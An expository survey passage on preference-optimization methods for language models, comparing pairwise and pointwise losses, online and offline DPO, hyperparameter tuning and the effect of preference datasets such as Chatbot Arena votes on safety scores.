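Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ASFT has the simplest of these pointwise losses, which treats each response as a separate yes-or-no example. Cal-DPO is partly a hybrid because it keeps a pairwise term and adds two terms that pull each response's log-ratio toward a fixed target. The study did not include KTO.

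For each base model, the researchers trained one SFT checkpoint with a single pass over about 208,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They then trained that checkpoint with each algorithm for one pass over about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They searched a grid of learning rates and betas and reported each algorithm's best result. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

This recipe changes ORPO and ASFT, which normally combine SFT with preference optimization, so the researchers first tested whether the change hurt either method. On Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback data for both steps, the original one-step ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Using only ORPO's preference term after a separate SFT step raised this to 24.1 percent, close to DPO's 23.4. The same change raised ASFT's win rate less, from 14.5 to 16.4 percent. Most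 of the original ORPO's deficit against DPO therefore came from how it handled SFT, not from how it compared responses.

The table shows the main results for the two Llama models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and the summarization figures are win rates against the dataset's reference summaries.

| Algorithm | Loss | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, Arena-Hard | 3B, summarization |
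|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 |
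| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, all eight algorithms roughly doubled the SFT checkpoint's AlpacaEval score and finished within 1.1 points of one another. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so this benchmark gives little reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Arena-Hard showed a small pairwise advantage of 1.4 points on average.

The two groups differed on Llama 3.1 8B, where the pairwise losses averaged 27.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise losses averaged 22.6 percent. Excluding ASFT reduces the gap from 5.1 points to 4.5. ASFT, the worst of the eight losses, still improved on the SFT checkpoint by 10.5 points, well over half of the best loss's gain. The average gain across all eight was 14.9 points.

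The researchers tested whether the split could be a coincidence by considering all 70 ways of dividing the eight algorithms into two groups of four. At 8B, the pairwise–pointwise division produced the largest gap on each of four measures, including MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored by a different judge. At 3B, the results were mixed. The test treats the eight algorithms as the whole population, so it can't show how a ninth would perform.

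On Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, every pairwise loss again scored higher than every pointwise one on both benchmarks. Some margins were narrow. On AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 6.9 percent, IPO scored 24.5 and SimPO 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Cal-DPO and 21.5 for NCA. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3 percent, IPO 15.9 and Cal-DPO 12.7. The gap between SimPO and IPO, both pairwise, was larger than the gap between IPO and the pointwise Cal-DPO, so the pairwise–pointwise distinction leaves much of the difference in scores unexplained.

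Llama 3.2 3B was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared 500 of its summaries with the reference summaries. Seven algorithms each won between 90.2 and 92.6 percent of the comparisons, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest. The sampling error is about 1.3 points, so the order of these seven could easily be due to chance. Only ASFT, at 87.2 percent, was clearly behind, though it still scored far above the SFT checkpoint's 35.6 percent.

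Judges have biases, so the researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems and checked the final answers automatically. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 24.0 percent of problems after SFT, 30.8 to 31.0 percent after training with a pointwise loss, and 31.5 to 32.8 percent after training with a pairwise loss. At 7 billion parameters, the scores for the two types of loss overlapped. The pairwise advantage at the larger size can't be due to a judge's taste in prose, but it averages only 1.5 points, while preference optimization with either type of loss added at least 6.8.

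The size of the gap on Llama 3.1 8B is less certain than its direction. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so better settings may lie outside the grid. The search also tried only one learning rate for SimPO on this model. Each setting was run only once, but every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise loss when averaged over each loss's three best settings.

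### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias. A loss works with a score $r(x,y)$ for each response, such as DPO's log-ratio. The bias of a prompt is the average score of its responses in the dataset:

$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

If training has made every response to one prompt more likely and every response to another less likely, the two prompts have different biases. The model can still rank the responses to each prompt correctly, because shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does not change their order.

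Shifting both responses' scores by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Suppose that beta is 1, the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The gradient of ASFT's pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up with magnitude 0.05 and the rejected score down with magnitude 0.73, so their average falls. If the scores are instead 1 and −1, the gap is the same, but both magnitudes are 0.27 and the average doesn't change. DPO's pairwise loss pushes the scores in opposite directions with magnitude 0.12 in both cases.

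The researchers hypothesize that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to correct these averages, even for pairs it already ranks correctly. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to do this and also learn the ranking. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to make much progress on the correction. The correction takes capacity away from learning the harder pairs only when the task is of intermediate difficulty. This would explain why the losses tied on summarization and on the 3B chat model but differed on the 8B chat model.

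They tested the idea on neural networks with one to eight hidden units. Each artificial prompt had two responses, each with a numerical quality, and in one condition they added 0.9 to both qualities for half of the prompts. All the losses ranked the responses equally well without this bias. When it was present, pointwise losses removed more of it from the learned scores, while pairwise losses ranked more accurately at three hidden units. With more than four units, all the losses again performed alike. The researchers repeated each configuration a thousand times, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

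The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur, but the evidence that it explains the language-model results is weaker. On Llama 3.1 8B, models trained with pairwise losses did retain more prompt bias, as predicted, but this follows from the form of the losses and doesn't show that removing the bias made the other models worse. Also, one hidden unit was matched to a 3B model, and three to an 8B model, after the results were known. A stronger test would be to vary the amount of prompt bias in a language model's training data and measure whether the gap changes.

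The researchers also conclude that the form of the loss matters more than the score it uses. ORPO and ASFT both score a response by its odds, yet they finished 7.4 points apart at 8B. An experiment that tested two other scores, AlphaPO and forward KL, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss also supports this conclusion. On the mathematics benchmarks with the 14B model, the pairwise version scored higher both times, with 31.6 to 29.2 percent for AlphaPO and 28.4 to 27.5 percent for forward KL. However, the pairwise forward-KL loss was still 2.4 points below the weakest of the original four pointwise losses, so a poor choice of score can lower results more than using a pointwise loss does.

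### How much supervised fine-tuning the losses need

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of data in the separate SFT step that preceded every algorithm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven fractions of UltraChat, from 1 percent (2,079 conversations) to all of it, then applied each preference loss with the settings that had worked best on the checkpoint trained on the full dataset. With 10 percent of the conversations, the final models reached at least 95 percent of their full-data AlpacaEval scores. Training on 5 to 10 percent, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, gave most of the benefit.

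The ranking of the losses was less stable with less data. DPO and IPO did best with less than 5 percent of the data, which the researchers link to those losses' use of a reference model. ASFT came last with the full dataset but overtook ORPO and SimPO at 3 percent. The results of a comparison of preference losses thus depend partly on the earlier SFT step, even when every loss starts from the same checkpoint.

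The result suggests that a short SFT step is enough to prepare a base model for preference optimization with any of the eight losses, at least for answering ordinary instructions well, which is mostly what AlpacaEval tests. It does not show that 10,000 examples are enough for everything an assistant does, and the later UltraFeedback training supplied tens of thousands more responses.

### A wider field on a small model

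Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues' *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025) compared a broader range of algorithms, including reinforcement-learning methods. The abstract gives the number as seventeen, but the table of win rates lists eighteen. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless responses in dialogue. For each task, they started with a version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been trained for that task. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, and did over 3,500 training runs in total.

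The differences were much larger than those among the eight offline losses. A 7-billion-parameter judge compared each trained model with its SFT checkpoint, so a 50 percent win rate means no improvement. REINFORCE is a simple predecessor of PPO that makes a response more likely in proportion to its reward. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own responses.

| Algorithm | Summarization win rate | Dialogue win rate |
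|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

Some of this spread comes from methods that few people would use on a language model. For example, deep Q-networks, which became well known for playing Atari games, made the model worse than its starting checkpoint. Spangher and colleagues conclude that, among the more common methods, simple ones such as REINFORCE, DPO and best-of-N cloning can outperform PPO.

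The evaluation was too imprecise to support a detailed ranking. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the results do not distinguish GRPO from DPO on either task. The researchers put the judge's accuracy at 70 percent. If its errors were random, a model that truly won 60 percent of comparisons would appear to win 54 percent, and a real ten-point difference between algorithms would shrink to four. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward a certain style, could also create apparent differences where none exist.

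PPO may also have ranked low because the search covered too few of its settings. The researchers tuned the same number of settings for every algorithm, but PPO has more than most. They varied only its learning rate, the weight of its KL penalty, and its sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's responses are. The best runs of many algorithms used the lowest learning rate available, so this grid too may have missed some optima.

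The DPO in this study was an online version that collected new preferences during training, so its high score is not evidence for offline DPO. The comparison suggests that an online method can do well without PPO's machinery. To measure how much online training contributes, researchers have to keep the loss the same and change only the responses.

### Online and offline training

The early comparisons favoured online training but did not isolate its effect. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared offline DPO with PPO and found that PPO did better. They attributed this partly to DPO's need for better coverage and partly to a harder optimization problem. But PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its separate reward model and the source of its responses, any of which could have contributed to the result. A later section covers experiments on several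 preference datasets, which show how far the PPO–DPO gap varies.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online methods did better and used a series of controlled variations to look for the cause. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data was enough to explain the gap. Offline training made models good at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at writing responses, while online training had the opposite effect. A falling loss on stored pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will write.

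Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, removed the most obvious confounder by using DPO's loss for both kinds of training. They worked with Pythia, a family of open base models, on the Reddit summarization task. Offline DPO learned from the human preference pairs. For the online version, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a reward model on the same human pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint.
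2. The language model wrote 25 summaries of each post.
3. The reward model ranked the summaries, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair.
4. The language model trained on the new pairs with DPO's loss and the same settings as the offline version.

The online version did clearly better across three seeds with the same number of training steps. A further round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

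This result is puzzling because the reward model learned people's preferences only from the same human pairs, and summaries that the language model writes can't add information about those preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions and with equally expressive reward and language models, the online and offline methods have the same optimum.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that generated the training responses. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it either on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations or on mathematics problems. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to form each pair. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout. Semi-online DPO switched to the latest model every 5,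 10 or 100 training steps, and online DPO did so at every step. They compared these with GRPO, which was also online but used a different loss.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new responses every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
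| DPO, new responses every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

The first two columns show results for models trained on chat, and the Math500 column shows results for models trained on mathematics, tested on a set of 500 problems. Switching from offline to online training with the DPO loss added 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, 12 on Arena-Hard and 5 on Math500. Switching from the DPO loss to the GRPO loss while staying online lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8 points, raised the Arena-Hard score by 4, and barely changed the Math500 score.

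Training can get most of this benefit without being fully online. In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. On chat, training was unstable with an interval of 100 steps. With an interval of 10, it nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard. Longer intervals are practical because many responses can be generated in parallel before the model changes.

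The 30-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 probably overstates the improvement in general helpfulness. Responses grew longer during online chat training because the reward model favoured length. The benchmark adjusts for length, however, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose their checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. The chat-trained model's score on Math500 also fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Online training is better at raising the reward, even where the reward model is a poor guide. The model trained on both chat and mathematics scored 57.3 percent on Math500.

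The study was also a hard test for offline DPO. Chat training lasted 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the prompts, while the model that wrote the offline responses never changed. As training went on, those responses became less and less like what the model in training would write. A single pass, as in the comparison of eight losses, would give the two models less time to diverge.

### The loss or the responses?

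In both 2025 experiments, the gap remains when the loss is the same, which suggests that the responses matter more than the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues' earlier result is consistent with this, since PPO's clipped loss mostly matched DPO when both methods used only stored responses. However, online training also needs something to judge the fresh responses, so the reward model could account for part of the gain.

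Stored responses tend to differ from the model's own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. On average, every starting model assigned a higher probability to its own responses than to the dataset's.

Swamy and colleagues removed this mismatch by building a new preference dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the better of each pair. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as one round of online DPO from the same checkpoint. The online advantage returned in the next round, when the improved model wrote new summaries and the reward model ranked them. Whether an algorithm is offline thus seems to matter less than how closely its training responses match what the model currently writes.

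Weak regularization is another possible cause, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes much of the gap to it. Song and colleagues showed with their hybrid method that it contributes. But the KL penalty they added did not close the whole gap with online training, and the two versions in Swamy and colleagues' main experiment used the same regularizer.

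The number of fresh pairs did not explain the result either. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set with extra prompts, the win rate hardly changed.

They favour the explanation that a summary is easier to judge than to write. If so, a reward model has a simpler task to learn than a language model, and can learn it better from the same pairs. Online training then searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, and so passes on what the reward model has learned. Two findings support this. Reward models predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than DPO models of the same size trained on the same data. And when the researchers used a reward model to select the best of many summaries, a reward model much smaller than the language model did almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large network.

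Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, calling this the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The evidence also comes mainly from summarization. If the hypothesis is right, fresh responses help because they let the model use a good judge, and they should help less on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The two candidate causes would then be parts of one process, in which the responses determine what the judge can correct.

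Developers can get some of the benefit without running a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of responses with the current model before training starts and mixing the resulting pairs with an existing dataset. But the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that in online training, a model can learn only from what it produces. If it never writes a good answer to some kind of question, the judge has no good answer to choose, whereas a stored dataset can contain one from a stronger model.

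### What tuning does to claimed advantages

One badly chosen setting can make a larger difference than any found between the eight offline losses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) introduced RDPO and ML-RDPO, two variants of DPO that use the size of the rating gap between two responses. Tuning one setting in each on a 7-billion-parameter model produced AlpacaEval win rates from 2.4 to 23.5 percent for ML-RDPO and from 11.7 to 23.4 percent for RDPO. With its worst setting, each variant scored below the SFT checkpoint's 15.1 percent. Their best scores differed by less than a tenth of a point, with a standard error of about 1.5. A paper that tuned one variant and gave the other a poor default could have reported a lead of 12 or even 21 points.

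Tuning had a similar effect in the comparison of eight losses. ORPO and ASFT have no beta in their original forms, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added beta and tuned it, which raised ASFT's summarization win rate by 43.4 points to 87.2 percent. Without that change, ASFT would have been only 8 points better than SFT. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning beta added 8.3 points to ASFT's AlpacaEval score and 3.5 to ORPO's. With beta at 1, ORPO would have been about 2 points behind DPO, but after tuning it finished 1.4 points ahead.

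ORPO's lead depended on comparing each loss at its best setting. ORPO's best setting scored 28.3 percent, the highest of any loss, but its three best settings averaged 25.7 percent, the lowest of the four pairwise losses. IPO had the highest average, 27.1 percent. Someone with little time to tune might prefer an algorithm that does well at several settings.

The best hyperparameter values don't transfer reliably either. DPO's best beta was 0.05 for summarization, 0.01 for chat at 3B and 0.003 for chat at 8B, all below the common default of 0.1. This is a particular concern for studies that use published defaults, such as Li's comparison of twenty DPO variants.

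Online training remains better after more careful tuning. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores than earlier studies, but online DPO still did better with the same settings. The pairwise advantage at 8B also held in one large search, although several of the best learning rates were at the edge of the grid.

Nobody has yet run a search large enough to show how much tuning it takes to rank preference-optimization algorithms reliably. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) offers some guidance from reinforcement learning on control tasks, with 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset. Settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92 percent of combinations. On tasks with a fixed set of possible actions, rankings came close to their final order within 10 to 25 trials, about the number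 in the grids that Gorbatovski, Spangher and their colleagues used. On tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint, the order kept changing even after the scores had nearly stopped improving. A developer who only wants a good model can therefore stop tuning sooner than a researcher who wants to say which algorithm is best.

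## Experiments that cross algorithms with preference datasets

In experiments that vary both the algorithm and the training data, the data usually affect the finished assistant more than the algorithm does. The size of the gap depends on which datasets the researchers include, and for some skills the algorithm matters almost as much.

The main early evidence comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT checkpoint that the Allen Institute for AI had built on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on fourteen preference datasets, then with both DPO and PPO on five. Later studies have used stronger models than Llama 2.

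### Fourteen datasets under DPO

Some datasets recorded human judgments of the responses, some used votes on web forums, and some used a language model to compare the responses. Ivison and colleagues tested every trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The table shows nine of the fourteen results.

| Dataset | Judge | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
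|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | model | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | model | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | people | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
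| StackExchange | web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | people | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | people | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | people | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Three datasets left the model worse than SFT alone, and five others improved it by less than half a point. Safety scores ranged much more widely, from 58.1 to 93.1, but the two Chatbot Arena datasets account for nearly all of that spread. Models trained on the other twelve datasets scored between 89.5 and 93.1. Factual knowledge hardly changed, with all fourteen models within a point of one another.

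The number of pairs in a dataset was a poor predictor of its value. HelpSteer had about a seventeenth as much data as HH-RLHF but did as well. Ivison and colleagues point out that HelpSteer and the better version of UltraFeedback both averaged separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing pairs by UltraFeedback's single overall rating instead gave a slightly worse model.

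Size can still matter within one dataset. In their second experiment, the researchers cut StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908. The DPO model's truthfulness score fell from 67.4 to 56.2, about what the model scored after SFT alone.

### Five datasets under DPO and PPO

The second experiment used Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena 2023 and the averaged-ratings version of UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, while Chatbot Arena had 20,465. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took PPO's prompts from that dataset. They chose settings for both algorithms in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

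| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Mean of the two | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 61.60 | +1.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 58.55 | +0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 57.85 | +0.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.00 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 55.30 | +1.2 |
| Mean | 57.72 | 58.40 | 58.06 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset. The overall difference was 0.7 points, which was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Training on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours to train PPO's reward model. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised the mean score by 6.3 points, nine times PPO's advantage over DPO.

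The overall difference is small because larger differences in individual categories partly cancel. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a problem step by step before answering, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

PPO also requires a reward model and a set of prompts, so Ivison and colleagues varied those too. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58 percent, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with it had a slightly lower overall average, 61.6. Adding mathematics and coding prompts did not raise the overall average either.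 The researchers ranked the preference data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

### Calculating variance shares

Variance shares put a number on the first part of that ranking. The shares below are calculated from Ivison and colleagues' published scores and do not appear in their paper. The method splits each score into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

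Here $y_{ij}$ is the score for dataset $i$ and algorithm $j$, and $m$ is the mean of all ten scores, 58.06. The dataset effect $a_i$ is the dataset's mean minus $m$, and the algorithm effect $b_j$ is the algorithm's mean minus $m$. The remainder, $c_{ij}$, is the interaction. For PPO on UltraFeedback, the score of 62.2 is the sum of 58.06, a dataset effect of 3.54, an algorithm effect of 0.34 and an interaction of 0.26.

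Squaring the effects stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. The squares then add up exactly:

$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-m)^2 \;=\; 2\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; 5\sum_j b_j^2 \;+\; \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2$$

The factors 2 and 5 appear because each dataset effect applies to two scores and each algorithm effect to five. For the overall average, this gives 44.78 = 43.11 + 1.16 + 0.51, so the dataset accounts for 96 percent of the variation, the algorithm for 3 percent and their interaction for 1 percent.

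The same calculation for individual skills gives a less uniform result.

| Score | Sum of squares | Dataset | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 44.8 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Instruction following | 67.7 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Safety | 665.7 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Truthfulness | 342.6 | 88% | 5% | 8% |
| Reasoning | 34.0 | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Coding | 57.4 | 43% | 37% | 20% |

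If scores varied only by chance, the expected shares of the variation would be 44 percent for the dataset, 11 percent for the algorithm and 44 percent for the interaction, because five datasets can differ in more ways than two algorithms can. The overall result is far from that pattern, but the reasoning result is fairly close to it. For coding, the algorithm's share is well above 11 percent, and PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets.

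When each combination has only one score, the interaction share also includes any chance variation between training runs. The shares describe the particular datasets and algorithms tested, so what they can prove about where an assistant's behaviour comes from is a separate question.

Leaving out Chatbot Arena changes the overall shares very little, to 96, 2 and 1 percent. For safety, it removes almost all the variation, reducing the sum of squares from about 666 to 2.6, because the remaining eight scores all lie between 91.8 and 93.4.

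PPO's apparent safety advantage also disappears when Chatbot Arena is excluded. Averaged over all five datasets, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO. It scored 12.1 points higher on Chatbot Arena (79.4 against 67.3) but averaged 0.2 points lower on the other four. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that PPO is generally safer. It shows that training on Chatbot Arena greatly lowered safety scores, and lowered them less in the PPO run.

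Ivison and colleagues do not explain why PPO lost less safety, but their settings suggest a possible reason. They trained with DPO for three passes through the data with a beta of 0.01, and with PPO for one pass with a beta of 0.05. Both differences would tend to keep the PPO model closer to its safe starting checkpoint. DPO might also have lost less safety with a single pass and a larger beta.

### Why the Chatbot Arena data lowered safety

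Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a prompt to two language models and vote for the response they prefer. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024. Nobody instructs the voters to reward caution, so someone who asks for something harmful is likely to vote for the model that provides it.

Several analyses of the votes support this account. Pasch (2025) examined nearly 50,000 comparisons and found that users penalised models heavily for refusing on ethical grounds. According to figures cited in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), such refusals cut a response's win rate from 36 to 8 percent. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at pairs in which moderation software flagged only one response as toxic; the other was often a refusal. Voters chose the flagged response 51 percent of the time and the other 28 percent, with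 ties making up the rest.

Annotators for other preference datasets reward different traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that annotators reward, found that Arena votes barely encouraged less harmful responses or ethical considerations. People who aren't casting votes also dislike refusals. Kireyev studied logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, comparing near-identical prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation.

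Preference training on such pairs makes a model more likely to comply and less likely to refuse. In *EvalTree*'s sample, the moderation software flagged 4.7 percent of user instructions as toxic and probably missed other toxic ones. If the proportion was similar in the 2023 dataset, around a thousand pairs could have caused most of the damage. The same training raised the DPO model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8, so the votes also contained useful information about helpfulness.

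In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) used an interpretable model of the preferences in seven datasets and found that Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. This is the best evidence that the votes themselves caused the safety problem, and it suggests that a developer could fix it while keeping the Arena prompts, the responses and the algorithm.

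### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Harmful votes are unusual, and most datasets differ in subtler ways. Two 2025 studies disagree about which of these differences matter. Both trained Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint with DPO, so they are easier to compare than most studies.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality levels, then built datasets from different combinations. SFT alone had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent as the quality of the rejected response varied. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. These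 figures are averages over three seeds.

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the quality gap between them. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built some datasets with similar gaps but chosen responses of different quality, and others with identical chosen responses but different gaps. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while wider gaps added 0.8 to 1.4. On GSM8K, better chosen responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore reflect a style that both the reward model and the benchmark's judge score highly.

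Their theory leaves more room for the gap than this suggests. Suppose chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$. For any two responses A and B, the dataset contains "A over B" and "B over A" in the ratio $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$ to $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. DPO's loss is lowest when the model's implied preferences match that ratio for every pair, which gives

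$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is exactly $\pi_w$, so the trained model imitates the chosen responses. If beta is 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024. DPO can therefore go well beyond imitating the chosen responses and exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones.

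*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng and colleagues, shows this in a simple case. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its responses. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81, and the model began turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original average almost unchanged.

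Geng and colleagues then tested whether weak responses could improve a stronger model in general. For every prompt, they used a response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as the chosen one and a response from the 1.5B version as the rejected one, without judging individual responses. The standard Tülu 3 data instead used responses from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Average of 11 benchmarks |
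|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 24.9 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 32.8 | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The weak pairs performed about as well as the expensive dataset. Their 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of several runs. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model outscored the Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses, which scored only 17.8 percent. The recipe also matched the standard preference data for another SFT checkpoint, OLMo 2 7B, and it worked with SimPO in place of DPO.

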